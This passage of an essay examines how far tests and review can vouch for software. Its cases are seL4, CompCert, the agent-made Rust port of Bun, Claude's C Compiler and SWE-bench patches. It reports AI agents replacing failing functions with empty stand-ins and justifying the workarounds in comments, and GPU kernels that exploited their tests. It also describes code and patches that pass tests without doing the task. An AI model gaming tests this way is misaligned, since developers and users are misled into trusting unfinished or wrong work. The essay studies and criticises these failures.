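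The seL4 proofs assumed that the hardware behaved as its manual described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. An attacker can measure small differences in timing and reconstruct secret data from them. The proofs remained valid, but they had never covered this kind of leak because their model of the hardware does not include timing.

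CompCert, a compiler that translates C into processor instructions, shows the same limit in a more ordinary fault. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several other compilers on random C programs, combining fuzzing with differential testing. They found more than 325 faults across the compilers. Every other compiler translated some programs wrongly, but about six years of computing time revealed no wrong translations in CompCert's verified core. The researchers did find faults in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. In one case, it produced an instruction for the PowerPC processor containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor had omitted this size restriction.

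## Bun: a million-line translation accepted on its test suite

Few programs have a formal specification like those behind seL4 and CompCert, so most developers rely on tests. In May 2026 AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, and Bun's developers accepted the translation mainly because it passed their existing tests. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs software packages, runs tests and prepares code for the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, uses it to run its programming tool Claude Code.

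Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), gives the fullest account of the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He works at Anthropic and did much of the translation with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, so he had a stake in its success. Outsiders have confirmed some of his claims and dispute others.

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. A program borrows memory while it runs and has to return each piece exactly once. If it returns a piece too early, it may keep using memory that now holds something else. Returning a piece twice can crash the program, and failing to return pieces gradually uses up the machine's memory. Zig programmers write the code that returns memory themselves. Rust's compiler adds most of that code automatically and rejects code that could use memory after returning it. For ordinary Rust code, this check rules out such use for every input,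 as a small proof would.

Bun's Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Their change added 1,009,272 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 84 forty-hour weeks to read them.

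### Eleven days in May

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the patterns in Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Agents went through every data structure in Bun and recorded how long the program needs each piece of memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 agents worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. None of this code worked yet, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

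Some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner's policy was to fix the process that produced the code and leave the code itself to the agents. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Once the whole program compiled, agents ran the tests and fixed whatever failed. The first run on Bun's build servers had failures in 972 test files, and two days later only 23 files failed. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, Sumner was still suggesting on 5 May that the new code might never become part of Bun. He changed his mind when he saw how many tests passed and how closely the Rust code matched the Zig code. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating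 system and processor, and he merged the translation into the main version of Bun.

### The grounds for accepting it

Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that use Bun from the outside, so the developers could run the same tests on the old version and the new one. Linux has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions, each checking a single result. Both numbers are somewhat lower for macOS and Windows. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were running.

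His statement leaves open whether anyone changed a test. Techzine reports that critics accused the developers of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Such changes can be legitimate. One of Bun's tests checks that a file with 25,000 levels of nesting produces an error, because the old version ran out of working memory on such files. The Rust version needs less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed because the program had improved. Somebody has to understand what a test was for to judge whether a change to it is legitimate.

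The agents also kept changing the code until the whole suite passed, so the clean final run is weaker evidence than passing 1.39 million held-out assertions would be.

AI reviewers provided further evidence. For every change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because an agent, much like a human author, is biased towards accepting code it has written.

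One of the bugs they caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Bun calls libuv, a library written in C, which closes the pipe a moment later and then calls a function that frees the pipe's memory. In the Rust version, however, Rust's automatic clean-up, the feature Sumner wanted, also freed that memory as soon as the block of code containing the pipe's variable ended. libuv would have kept using the freed memory, and the function would then have freed it again. The compiler accepted the code because it cannot check what a C library does with the memory it receives. The fix was a single call that stops Rust from freeing this memory automatically.

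This is a subtle mistake that many human reviewers would have missed. But Sumner describes only three of the bugs the reviewers caught and doesn't estimate how many they missed. The authors and reviewers were also copies of the same model, so their mistakes probably overlapped, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Sumner himself read a lot of the new code next to the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the two. He had told the agents to keep Bun's old structure, even where a Rust programmer would normally write something else. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig code therefore also understands the Rust code. Bun's developers could thus carry over what they knew about the old program, provided that the translation behaved as it appeared to.

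### What passed the tests and was still wrong

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion inside Bun itself. Programmers use such assertions to state something that should always be true, and the program stops if it is false. Simplified, the two versions were:

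```
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The code in brackets adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer is editing it, then compares the file's position in the list with the expected one. Zig always runs this code. Rust runs it in debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults, but removes the whole line from release builds, the faster versions that users receive. Bun's release builds therefore never added the file, and page refreshing broke in some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

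Tests on a debug build could not have revealed this fault, because the line worked there. A test on a release build would have needed the right kind of React project and an edit at the right moment. Comparing the two versions by eye was not much help either, since the lines look almost identical. A reader had to know that `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds and notice that this assertion also ran code the program needed.

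Another regression came from a number that an agent had filled in provisionally. Bun keeps long filenames in a shared list, and when the list is full it puts further names into extra blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in Zig but only 64 in Rust. Sumner says that this cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. His figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 extra blocks:

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

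8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Some real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, in which Bun tries to use one more block than it has. The Rust version crashed. The Zig version would have reached the bug only at 8.4 million names, and on macOS and Linux, where the developers had switched off the relevant safety check, it would have overwritten other memory instead of crashing.

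The wrong number made no difference to the result with fewer than 270,272 names, and evidently no test used more. A careful reader would have had a much better chance of catching this fault than the one involving the assertion. A comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder until a later phase of the work, so anyone who read that line or searched for unfinished code could have found the fault without running anything. Two AI reviewers had checked every line, yet the placeholder still reached users.

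Sumner describes two more regressions. In one, Bun crashed on certain texts with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. In the other, `bun update` printed the name of the package oxfmt as "oxfmtr".

After the merge, Bun's developers began fuzzing its parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and YAML. By July the fuzzing had run the parsers about 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes. It could not have found any of the four regressions that Sumner describes, because none of them was in these parsers. His team also carried out 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of Bun's changes for the week of the merge, mentions 36 security fixes but does not separate faults in the translation from older ones.

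### Old bugs and Kelley's objection

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. For example, the old version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to bundle code. After 2,000 bundling runs, it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the new version. The team had once tried to fix the leak in Zig but gave up on merging the fix, partly because without automatic clean-up they could not be confident that it was right.

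The hosting company Prisma saw similar improvements in its own service. One script used more than 900 MB of memory after about 96 repetitions on the old version, but stayed below about 120 MB on the Rust version even after 4,096. Prisma's database connections had also frozen whenever a paused machine resumed, but they recovered on the Rust version. This is good evidence from outside Anthropic, though only for the faults Prisma was looking for.

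Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of new, unreviewed code if they had failed to catch so many in the Zig code. He also thinks Sumner gave language features too much credit, because projects mainly get rid of bugs by spending time finding and fixing them.

Kelley is right that the tests were weak evidence about memory errors. Many of these errors occur only after an unusual sequence of events, such as a user's program changing data while Bun is still sending it, and more than a million assertions had not exposed them. But Sumner was relying on Rust's compiler to catch many of them, and the tests mainly had to show that the new version behaved like the old one. Neither check caught the missing file or the low limit on filenames, both of which are legal Rust. "Unreviewed"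 is too strong, since AI reviewers checked the code and Sumner read part of it, but no person read all of it.

Kelley and Sumner also disagree about how thoroughly the old version was tested. Sumner says that Bun's developers had been fuzzing it around the clock, whereas Kelley says they told Zig's developers they were not fuzzing anything. Kelley also argues that the gains in speed and file size had little to do with the new language. Zig supported the optimisation that Sumner credits for the speed, and the work that made Bun's files smaller could have been done in Zig. The announcement of the finished version, Bun (2026), supports his general point, since it attributes large savings in memory and processor time to changes in how Bun manages memory. These gains make the new version more useful, but they are little evidence that the translation was accurate.

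Other programmers were more impressed. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defended the decision because Sumner had followed a careful procedure rather than simply asking for a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer thought that others could repeat it if they had an engineer who knew the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite and enough money, though many companies lack at least one of these.

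### From the merge to the autumn

Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June, two months before its stable release. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. That is evidence from a very large number of computers, but they were all running the same program, which uses only some of Bun's features.

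The stable version, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge. Sumner had announced it for 7 July and then postponed it several times, which Tero Piirainen complained about shortly before the release in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The new version contained many other changes, so the translation does not explain the whole delay. Still, the translation passed the tests after eleven days, and the developers took much longer to prepare a version they were willing to release.

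Piirainen, a long-time user, also objected to the amount of unsafe code, in which programmers switch off some of Rust's memory checks. Sumner puts it at about 4 per cent of the total and says that most of the unsafe passages are single lines dealing with C or C++ libraries. A mistake in even one such line can damage memory that the rest of the program relies on, so the protection is incomplete. But the old Zig code had no comparable protection anywhere, and Piirainen goes too far when he suggests that the port failed to deliver memory safety.

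Bun 1.4 also passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older runtime it is meant to replace, than Bun 1.3 did. These tests usefully supplement Bun's own because other people wrote them for a different program. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 further issues and a new tool that finds type errors in TypeScript programs. The tool is also a port of an existing one, and the announcement notes that it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which check whether a program follows the language's rules.

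Later reports give no sign of a disaster. Allam's *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026) reports that the hosting company Trigger.dev moved its service to Bun 1.4.4 at the end of October. It mentions security fixes from that month, but the two it names concern a decompression library and a list of trusted certificates, and do not look like translation mistakes. In November, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) described four things that broke when a Japanese engineer upgraded. One was that Bun now rejects settings files that the old version had tolerated. The engineer refers readers to Bun's official list of incompatible changes, so at least some of the breakages were probably deliberate. Neither report gives a count of the faults that the translation introduced, and Sumner's count of 19 includes only those found by early July.

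### Ladybird's port and a stricter comparison

The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, had used a stricter check a few months earlier. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Andreas Kling (2026) describes translating part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust with two AI tools, Claude Code and Codex. This part turns JavaScript programs into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. Kling decided what to translate and in what order, and guided the tools with hundreds of small prompts.

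From the start, Kling required the new code to produce the same bytecode as the old code, byte for byte. It did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He then browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript on the pages he visited. Ladybird (2026) reported at the end of February that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

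This is differential testing with the original program as the oracle. A test in Bun's suite checks only the results its author thought of, whereas Kling's comparison detects any difference in the bytecode, even on a page nobody has written a test for. Willison thinks having a trusted older version to compare with makes AI-assisted programming much less risky. But somebody still has to supply an input that triggers the difference. If Bun's developers had compared their two versions this way, they would have missed the limit on filenames unless one of their projects had more than 270,272 filenames.

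Kling's method of requiring identical output suits a program that turns one text into another, because the same JavaScript should always give the same bytecode. But much of Bun's work involves networks, files and timing, so two correct runs can differ. The method also preserves the old program's mistakes, because any fix that changes the output counts as a failure. Kling accepted this for the first version. The Rust code even copies how the C++ code assigns temporary storage, and he plans to simplify the Rust code once the developers are ready to retire the C++ version.

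The two projects have since diverged further on how much of the work people should do. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying in August that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Willison quotes a June statement in which Kling wrote that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must also decide whether those changes belong there and answer for the consequences.

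## Claude's C Compiler: what new tests and an expert reader found

The agents that translated Bun and Ladybird had an older program to copy, but Claude's C Compiler was written from scratch. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written it in two weeks. He wanted to find the limits of what the model could do.

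The compiler translates C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software, into processor instructions. It is about 100,000 lines of Rust, and the agents' work cost just under $20,000. Carlini reported that it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL and the video game Doom.

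Carlini was open about the compiler's gaps. On x86 processors, it called GCC, the established free C compiler, for the 16-bit code that starts the machine, because its own version took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off.

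### Tests in place of a supervisor

Each agent worked in an endless loop. When it finished a task, a new session started with no memory of the last one, and the agent picked the next most obvious problem. No person or agent handed out the work, so the agents mostly decided what to do by looking at what failed. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

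This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's C Compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not causing the failure. If it failed, the script could move some of them back to GCC and try again. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard build of the kernel. If only one file causes the failure, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in about twelve rounds. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only when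 Claude's C Compiler compiled both, so Carlini needed a further search to find those.

The method finds a fault only if the kernel visibly fails. If the compiler miscompiles a rarely used driver, the machine still starts and no agent has a reason to look at the driver.

The agents fixed whatever failed and had little reason to touch code that no test reached, so the pass rate rose faster than the compiler's overall quality. Software can overfit its tests this way without anyone intending to cheat, just as a statistical model overfits when it describes the data it was built from better than new data. The GPU kernels were different because they got high scores by exploiting how their tests worked instead of doing the task.

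Even GCC's famous "torture" tests, which Carlini's agents used, can miss a new compiler's bugs, because they are based on where earlier compilers went wrong. According to GCC's *C Language Testsuites*, they are pieces of code that have historically broken easily. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), a paper on a compiler for machine-learning programs, notes that handwritten tests have a similar bias because engineers mostly test the corner cases they already have in mind.

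Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to find their security holes, was uneasy about his own result. He worried about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified. He wrote that when an agent works alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

### Random programs with one right answer

The next step was to test the compiler on programs that had played no part in its development. Two tools from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah can generate any number of such programs: Csmith, which the group used on CompCert, and the later YARPGen. Both are used mainly to find miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a valid program and silently produces instructions that do something else. Programmers dread these faults because they can search their own code for days without finding anything wrong with it.

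Random C that is useful for testing compilers is hard to generate, because the C standard gives no meaning to 191 kinds of action, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large for their type. Two correct compilers may treat a program containing such an action differently, so a difference between their results doesn't show that either has a bug. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains how the program generator Csmith avoids this problem. Csmith starts with one function and adds to it piece by piece, choosing at random among the constructs that C allows at that point. After each addition it checks whether the program still has a single meaning, and it discards the addition if not. It also wraps risky arithmetic in safety checks. The finished program does a long, pointless calculation, combines its global variables into one number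 and prints that number.

Csmith cannot predict the number, so it relies on differential testing between several compilers. Knight and Leveson found shared faults, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong number for a Csmith program. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in the internal stages, which differ greatly between compilers.

*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a different approach, in which YARPGen tracks the exact value of every variable while it writes the program. If a division would be by zero, YARPGen writes a multiplication instead. The tracked values also determine what the program should print. YARPGen uses numbers near the limits of their types more often, and it changes its probabilities from one program to the next, because otherwise thousands of random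 programs can turn out much alike.

Soon after the release of Claude's C Compiler, a report on its GitHub page listed miscompilations of 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs (Regehr, 2026). For comparison, Yang and colleagues had run a million Csmith programs through each of eleven GCC releases, and the worst release miscompiled about 4 in 10,000.

### Dividing by three

Regehr became curious and ran YARPGen and the compiler in a loop. A random program is far too long to study, so whenever one failed he used a tool called C-Vise to shrink it to a few lines that still triggered the fault. The important lines of one of these short programs are:

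```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
b = a / (long)3;
```

The rest of the program prints b. On 64-bit Linux, an `unsigned` number has 32 bits and ranges from 0 to about 4.29 billion. A `long` has 64 bits and can be negative. C divides only numbers of the same type, so it must first convert one of them. Because a `long` can hold every `unsigned` value, C converts the `unsigned` number to `long`, which leaves its value unchanged. It then divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and drops the remainder of 2, so the correct output is 1119164001.

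Claude's C Compiler got this wrong. Regehr does not report what it printed, but a later description of one of the repairs closely matches the program. Division is slow, so compilers use a faster method when dividing by a fixed number. To divide a signed 32-bit number by 3, the standard method is to multiply it by 1,431,655,766, which is slightly more than a third of 2^32, and then drop the last 32 binary digits of the product, which divides it by 2^32 and rounds down. The result is slightly too large before rounding, but for positive numbers below 2^31 the excess is always less than 1/3, so rounding down removes it.

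The compiler used a shortcut of this kind for numbers it had marked as fitting into a signed 32-bit type, and it had wrongly marked many unsigned numbers that way. For 3,357,492,005 the excess is about 0.52, so if the compiler used the standard shortcut, the program printed 1119164002, which is one too high. The shortcut fails only for numbers of 2^31 or more that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, or about one unsigned number in six. A programmer who checked only that 10 / 3 is 3 and that 3 billion / 3 is 1 billion would have missed the bug.

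Ten of the eleven bugs Regehr found involved the sign or the width of a whole number. In one, the compiler could treat −8 as negative in a calculation with unsigned numbers, where C requires converting it to 4,294,967,288. Regehr thinks most of these mistakes come from writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely, and that a serious compiler would not contain them. This is a little harsh, since Yang and colleagues found a similar mistake in the GCC that came with one version of Ubuntu Linux, and another in an unproved part of CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover these conversions.

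### Eleven repairs that nobody read

Regehr, who does not program in Rust, gave each short program to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a regression test. Codex could compare its results with those of GCC and LLVM, the other leading free compiler, but had no further guidance. After eleven fixes, an overnight YARPGen run of about 200,000 programs found no more miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which also found nothing in about 200,000 programs.

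By the rule of three, each clean run puts the failure rate below 3 in 200,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The Csmith result is more convincing because Codex had made all eleven fixes in response to YARPGen programs, so Csmith served as a held-out test. The failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14 per cent to no observed failures, which would not have happened if the fixes had suited only the programs that prompted them.

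The bound applies only to programs like those the tool generates. The version of Csmith that Yang and colleagues describe never produces text strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions. The version of YARPGen that Regehr used produces no function calls inside its test code and hardly any loops. Almost all real C programs contain some of these features, and 200,000 clean tests don't bound how often the compiler mistranslates those features.

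A test generator can miss a rare bug even when some of the programs it can generate would trigger it. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one bug may affect 1 per cent of test programs, another 0.01 per cent and another 0.0001 per cent. A run of 200,000 programs will almost certainly reveal the second but has about a four in five chance of missing the third. They also report that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found large numbers that Csmith's programs did not trigger.

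The bound does not mean that the repaired compiler is better than GCC, even though all eleven GCC releases in the 2011 study had a failure rate higher than 1.5 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues ran GCC at five levels of optimisation, and Regehr says the vast majority of the bugs that random testing finds in compilers like GCC are in their optimisers. Claude's C Compiler does little optimisation, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong.

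Regehr could not say whether Codex's fixes were good in any sense except that they seemed to work. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler," he wrote, using the popular term for software that an AI writes and nobody reads.

Regehr relied on tests, and he knew exactly what they could do. He had helped create both tools, and he limited his conclusion to the part of C that they cover. He still needed to understand C. In one case C-Vise had shrunk a program until it no longer had a defined meaning, and Codex went badly wrong trying to make the compiler handle it. Regehr noticed and threw the change away. Relying on tests also carried little risk for him, because he was not planning to build anything on the compiler. A company that wanted to ship products with it would have more reason to read the eleven fixes, since a fix can stop a miscompilation and still leave the code slower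 or harder to change.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which somebody did read the repairs. An agent had written a compiler called Axon, guided by one small set of benchmark programs. Axon is partly verified. Each optimisation must produce a certificate showing that it preserved the program's meaning, and Axon discards the optimisation if a checker that has been proven correct rejects the certificate. Most new random tests exposed either a defect or a rejected certificate. An agent eliminated all of these failures with a small number of repairs, and none appeared on random tests it had not seen. Rinard examined the code of every repair and found no sign that any had been tailored to the tests. In both compilers, then, faults outside the original tests were common but took few repairs to fix.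 Regehr stresses that this was not guaranteed, since an AI could have built a compiler so specialised for its tests that no small set of repairs would help.

### Lattner reads the source

Two weeks before Regehr's experiment, Chris Lattner had predicted a worse result. Lattner, who built LLVM's C compiler, Clang, had looked through the source code, design documents and change history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. Its structure was familiar to him because it closely follows LLVM and GCC. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had aimed to pass tests, where a person would have looked for general solutions.

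Lattner gives three examples. The optimiser reads the finished processor instructions back in as text and edits them, whereas compilers normally improve a program in a structured internal form. The parser, which works out the structure of the C code, handles errors badly. And the compiler does not appear to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions such as the one for printing. Instead, the parts its tests needed seemed to be written directly into the compiler. He considered the header problem the biggest of the three and a sign that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite. He thought the public bug reports appeared to confirm this.

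The reports support the prediction. The first, filed within hours of the release, was that the compiler could not compile "Hello world", the example in its own instructions. On a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, it could not find two standard header files. A developer's own computer often has such files in the expected place, so a test can pass there and fail elsewhere. The details fit Lattner's explanation less well. According to the error message that harshanu.space reproduces, the compiler failed at line 34 of the system's header for input and output, so it was reading at least that system header. The two headers it could not find are ones that a compiler is supposed to supply itself.

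His remark about the optimiser also needs qualifying, because harshanu.space counts 15 optimisation steps that operate on a structured internal form. The criticism fits a later stage that tidies up processor instructions, and one of Regehr's eleven bugs was in such a stage. The stage merged a comparison with the jump that depended on it, even when another value had since replaced the comparison's result. Most of the other ten bugs were in code that Lattner's three examples do not cover.

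Lattner was therefore right that the compiler would fail on new programs. If he also meant that its design made those failures hard to fix, Regehr's result is evidence against him, at least for the arithmetic that the two tools test. But Carlini's experience supports Lattner. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and fixes frequently broke something else. It may be easier to make small corrections to arithmetic in a poorly designed compiler than to add new features.

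### What each method could see

The bugs that fuzzing found and the flaws that readers found hardly overlap. Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so they cannot show that the compiler accepts invalid ones. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), written by someone who has worked on industrial compilers and published a book on the C standard, reported this problem after a few hours of reading and some small tests. The compiler accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and two variables with the same name in the same scope. The problem is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it, and a free collection of suitable tests already exists.

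Readers would have had difficulty finding the division-by-three mistake, because the shortcut and the rule for when to use it are both correct. The mistake was in separate code that decided which numbers were small enough. Reading the source can also make the compiler look better than it is. The source contains code for a well-known optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but when Shape of Code looked at the instructions produced for a few tests, the compiler had not applied it.

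Both methods miss some faults. When harshanu.space compiled the database SQLite with Claude's compiler, every query in the test gave the correct result, but the run took over two hours, compared with ten seconds for GCC's version without optimisation. One query took 158,000 times as long as in GCC's version. harshanu.space attributes the slowdown to inefficient instructions repeated a billion times. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GCC's version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion repetitions. The two versions probably answered the query by different methods. If so, the compiler may have mistranslated the code that chooses the method, and a test that checks only the answers would not reveal it.

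The effort that testing and reading require is hard to compare. Regehr's final check took two nights of computer time and very little of his own time, but Csmith alone has 40,000 lines of code, and his group had spent years developing both tools. Anyone can now reuse them on the next C compiler with almost no extra work. The two readers needed perhaps a few hours each, plus decades of experience that few people have, and someone would have to read the next compiler from the beginning.

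The repairs show one advantage of reading the code. According to Codex's summaries, two of the eleven bugs came from the same function. Other parts of the compiler called it to look up a number's C type, but it could return the type the compiler used to store the number, which is sometimes wider. Codex corrected one use of the function after one program failed, and another use after a second program failed. A programmer who understood the first bug would have searched the source for every other use of the function. Regehr's tests can find a faulty use only if a random program happens to reach it.

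## Code patches that pass their tests and are rejected by maintainers

Regehr could leave eleven unread fixes in a compiler because he had no plans to use it. The maintainers of an open-source project, the programmers who decide what goes into it, rarely have that freedom. Volunteers, and increasingly AI agents, send them patches, which are changes to existing code. Somebody will later have to repair or build on every patch they accept. Maintainers therefore have reasons to reject a patch that passes every test, and a blind study shows that they often do.

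### Plausible and correct patches

The problem is older than language models. In the early 2010s, researchers built systems that repaired programs automatically. Such a system took a faulty program and a set of tests, tried small changes, and kept any that made all the tests pass. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct if it removes the fault.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from three of these systems. Most of the reported patches were not plausible, meaning that they did not pass all the tests, but errors in the evaluation had hidden the failures. Few of the patches that did pass were correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) reports that, on a set of 105 faults and other changes, the GenProg system found correct patches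 for 2 and plausible but wrong patches for 16. AE's counts were 3 and 24, and RSRepair's were 2 and 8.

Most of the plausible patches simply deleted functionality. Suppose an online shop's program crashes when it calculates the discount on an empty basket, and a test checks for the crash. Deleting the discount calculation makes the test pass. If no other test covers discounts, the repair system reports success.

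Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove or skip code, to see how well deletion alone would work. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-validate Patch Generation Systems*, a talk looking back on the work, Long says that Kali outperformed the more advanced systems. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a fault in the programming language PHP for which Kali's patch did the same as the developers' own, which removed a condition from the code. But the harmful deletions also passed the tests, so someone had to know what the code was for to distinguish them from this patch.

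### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks for AI systems, also judges patches by tests. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature that the project's developers have since dealt with. The AI receives the issue's text and the code as it was before the developers' fix, and writes a patch.

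The grader then runs two groups of tests that the AI has not seen, and the patch has to pass both. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure there means the patch caused a regression. Because the tests are held out, the agent cannot keep changing its code until they pass, as the agents working on Bun did.

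In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many bad tests remained. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Often the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task they use a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. Other tests covered more than the issue described. One issue is about a function that misses a root of an equation, but the tests also cover two other issues that the developers had fixed in the same patch.

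OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which must have been in the model's training data. The tests for those tasks therefore no longer count as held out.

The grader rejects good patches because of flawed tests, and it also accepts bad ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, 2025) used differential testing to compare patches from three AI tools with the developers' own. It found that the grader had counted 7.8 per cent of patches as correct although they failed the developers' full test suite. It also found that 29.6 per cent of the plausible patches behaved differently from the developers' patch on some input. A difference is not always a mistake, since an issue may allow more than one behaviour, but more than a quarter of the differences arose because the AI's patch changed more of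 the program's behaviour than the developers' patch did.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often maintainers would accept patches that the grader passes. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

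The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They reviewed it on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for changes. The developers' own patches for such issues changed only about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers were judging small changes.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. Their decisions therefore contain some error, and comparing them directly with the test results would be unfair to the AI. METR corrects for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68 per cent.

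Suppose that a model's patches pass the tests on 60 issues out of 100, and that the maintainers accept 34 of them. The gap looks like 26 percentage points. But the same maintainers would have accepted only about 68 of 100 patches by the projects' own developers, so the model gets

34 / 68 = 50 per cent

of what human work would have achieved. The test score stays at 60 per cent, because all the human patches pass the tests, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

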